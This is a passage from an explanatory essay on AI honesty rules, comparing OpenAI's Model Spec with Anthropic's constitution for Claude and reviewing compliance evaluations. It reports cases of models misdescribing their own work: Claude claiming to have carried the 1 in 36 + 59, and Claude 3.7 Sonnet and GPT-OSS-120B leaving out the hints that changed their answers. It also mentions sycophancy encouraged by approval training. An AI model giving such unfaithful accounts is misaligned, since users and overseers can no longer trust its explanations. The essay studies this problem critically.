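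If the proof of an answer succeeds, that answer is right, however often the model errs elsewhere. The model proves most but not all of its answers, so an answer whose proof fails may still be right. As with Lean, this works only for answers that a program can check.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) applied a looser version to proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. One model learned to grade proofs, and another learned to write them and assess its own work. The second model was rewarded more for admitting an error than for falsely claiming that its proof was correct. The resulting system reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that it could solve hard problems, but not whether human readers would catch more of its errors. Its grader was again a language model that could make mistakes.

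### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both contain rules about the reasons a model gives and rules about honesty towards the user, and these two sets of rules can conflict.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An August revision had already added a section called "Be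 clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published the previous October describes what honesty involves. A model should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. By default, it should not mislead anyone by making false statements or deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. It should not change its factual answers to suit the user's opinion, a habit that approval training can encourage. On subjective questions, it should state its assumptions and give a thoughtful rationale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little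 guidance on hard cases.

OpenAI's first Spec, from May 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging every answer would avoid the worst outcome, but hedges help the user spot errors only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. When it thinks before answering, it may explore freely, but the trace should be faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that drives the answer, and the answer should follow from that reasoning. A separate rule bars Claude from influencing people in ways that bypass their judgement, but allows it to give them evidence and sound arguments.

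Neither company's honesty rules require a model to cite a source for every claim, so a model could follow them and still give reasons that a reader has no practical way to check.

### Keeping one rule and breaking the other

Claude's account of 36 + 59 is the simplest conflict between the two rules, because it soundly justified the answer but falsely described how Claude got it. Claude could have followed both rules by writing that the user can check the sum by carrying the 1, without claiming to have done so itself.

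An accurate explanation of a model's answer can also be a weak justification for it. Suppose a model writes that it chose option B because a note in the question attributed that answer to a professor. If that is true, the model has been candid about why it chose B, but it has given the user little reason to think B is right.

In a third case, from the 2025 Spec, a developer who builds a product on OpenAI's model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it replies that it doesn't and argues that the policy contradicts itself. OpenAI counts this reply as compliant, but notes that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. The user can weigh the argument on its merits but can't learn from it why the model took that side. OpenAI adds that some forms of intentional deception would break its usage policies.

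Users can't easily check for themselves, because OpenAI shows them at most a summary of the reasoning trace. According to the 2025 Spec, OpenAI hides the full trace because it may contain material that violates policy and because showing it could help competitors. So users can't use the trace as an explanation, and any justification has to be in the answer itself.

### Whether models comply

OpenAI describes the Spec as a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely the models follow it. They wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each model's replies from 1 to 7. They took the median of five grades and counted a 6 or 7 as compliant.

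| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Honesty and transparency were among the areas that improved. Part of the overall gain may come from changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models. The model that did the grading also scored highest, though its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is small enough to be chance. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the figures don't weight the rules by importance. The conversations were everyday ones, with fewer than three for each point, and none were designed to trick the model. The test also predates the current Spec.

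The main limitation for justifications is that the grader saw only the conversation, the model's reply and a short note on what compliance meant. It could judge from these whether a model had admitted uncertainty or resisted a user's false belief, but not whether the reasons in the reply were the ones that produced the answer. It would have had no grounds to mark down Claude for saying it carried the 1.

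The hint experiments test that directly, and the results are worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces left out most of the hints that had changed its answers. This falls well short of what Anthropic's constitution now asks, although the model predates it. GPT-OSS-120B's final answers didn't mention the hints, which looks like the kind of omission OpenAI's rule forbids. But the rule covers only deliberate withholding, and neither the trace nor the answer can show whether an omission was deliberate.
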